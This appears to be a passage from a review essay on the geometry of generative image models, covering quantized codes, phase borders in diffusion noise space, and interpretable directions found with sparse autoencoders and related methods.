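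However, the comparison also favours vector quantization because Fang and colleagues used a fixed encoder that had been trained with it, so the encoder could not adapt its activations to a grid. Mentzer and colleagues trained the encoder together with FSQ, which let it adapt its activations to the grid. The two results are compatible, since free points describe a fixed set of activations better, but a flexible encoder can make a simple grid work almost as well. Fang and colleagues also measured reconstruction rather than the quality of newly generated images.

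FSQ's success shows that a network can store images in a few rounded axes with little loss of quality. It does not show that networks would develop such axes on their own, because the designers imposed them. Nor does it show that each axis has a meaning. The success of vector quantization is equally weak evidence that concepts are naturally regions. Mentzer and colleagues looked for single codes that stood for a fixed visual concept and found no evidence of them in either method. When they filled a whole grid with one code or drew codes at random, the decoder produced patches of texture. An image's content seems to depend on combinations of codes and on the decoder.

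### Borders in the noise of diffusion models

Diffusion models have no single latent space to examine because they produce new activations at each of many denoising steps, usually guided by a text prompt. According to *SCALEX* (2025), these repeated steps and multiple inputs make meaningful directions harder to find than in GANs. But if the model adds no randomness after the starting noise, that noise and the prompt determine the picture, so the noise acts like a GAN's latent code.

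In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) mapped part of the latent space of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 60,000 images from mixtures of three random noise patterns, all with the same vague prompt, and used CLIP to compare the images' content. The mixtures fell into distinct areas, which the researchers call phases. Within a phase, the path between two points along which the content changed least was almost straight. At the borders, tiny changes in the noise switched the picture between a mountain and a lion. When the researchers magnified one border, they found the two phases mixed together at ever finer scales, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

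The explanation is similar to the one for GANs. Lobashev and colleagues worked out a case with two equally common clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation *σ*. Two points on either side of the border separate at a rate proportional to 1 + (1 − *σ*²)/*σ*⁴. This expression equals 13 when *σ* is 0.5 and 9,901 when *σ* is 0.1. As the clusters get narrower, the border gets steeper and the strip of images between them gets thinner.

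This explains the sharp change but not the intricate shape, since two clusters on a line have only one clean border, at zero. The borders were also far from flat, unlike the sides of ideal cones. The phases depend partly on how they are measured, because they did not appear when the team compared pixels instead of content. Adding randomness during generation also blurred them.

The number of regions depends on how much noise remains. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) fixes the noise level and repeatedly feeds a denoiser's output back into it until each starting point settles at an end point. At low noise, an ideal denoiser has a separate end point for every training image, each with its own basin. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) proves that when the data are a set of separate points, the region where each point is the most probable outcome is a Voronoi cell,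 or a cell of a power diagram if some points are more common than others. Power diagrams also describe the polytopes of a ReLU layer, but here the data determine the cells.

As a diffusion model removes noise, an image's broad category emerges before its specific one. According to *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026), an image becomes either a vehicle or an animal at about twice the noise level at which it becomes a particular animal. Smaller regions thus form inside larger ones. The basins in language models may be nested in the same way.

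### Directions inside diffusion models

Directions in the same noise space differ greatly in how much they affect the image. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes changing the noise of a face generator along the principal components of the training images. Changes along the top 50 or 200 components altered the face in meaningful ways, while changes along the bottom 200 had almost no visible effect. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) also finds that in FLUX.1-Dev, a larger model that takes text prompts, most directions barely affect the content and a few, which depend on the prompt, affect it strongly. The noise has no preferred directions, so these differences must come from what the model learned.

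Sparse autoencoders also find usable directions in the activations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 of them on two diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. To make a dress red, for example, they searched for the direction whose most activating image patches best matched the text, and added it to the activations in the area covering the dress. Adding a single direction achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a comparison method that had access to activations from a finished image of the target. They chose the best strength for the added direction separately in each case, which inflates this figure. In one case, doubling the strength brought the picture no closer to the target and almost doubled the unwanted changes elsewhere.

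A direction found at one step may not fully describe a concept, since the activations change throughout generation. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore treats all the steps as one path. A linear map can largely predict the activations at one step from those at the step before, so an autoencoder trained on whole paths wastes much of its dictionary on content carried over from earlier steps. The method subtracts this predictable part first, which makes it easier to see when something new enters the image.

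Directions can also be specific to one prompt. For *ELROND* (2026), Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from a single prompt, such as one asking for a picture of an elf. They calculated how the vector for the word "elf" must change to make one picture more like another. They repeated this for many pairs and found a small set of directions, along which elves might vary from Christmas helpers to armoured warriors. As with the pretzel block in SDXL, a single concept has several dimensions of its own.

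They checked the method on a small model that drew squares, triangles and circles, and they knew how many attributes of each shape could vary. The method correctly estimated three dimensions for squares and four for triangles, but it estimated eight for circles, which had six. The directions it found for circles included almost all the true ones, along with some that did not correspond to any attribute.
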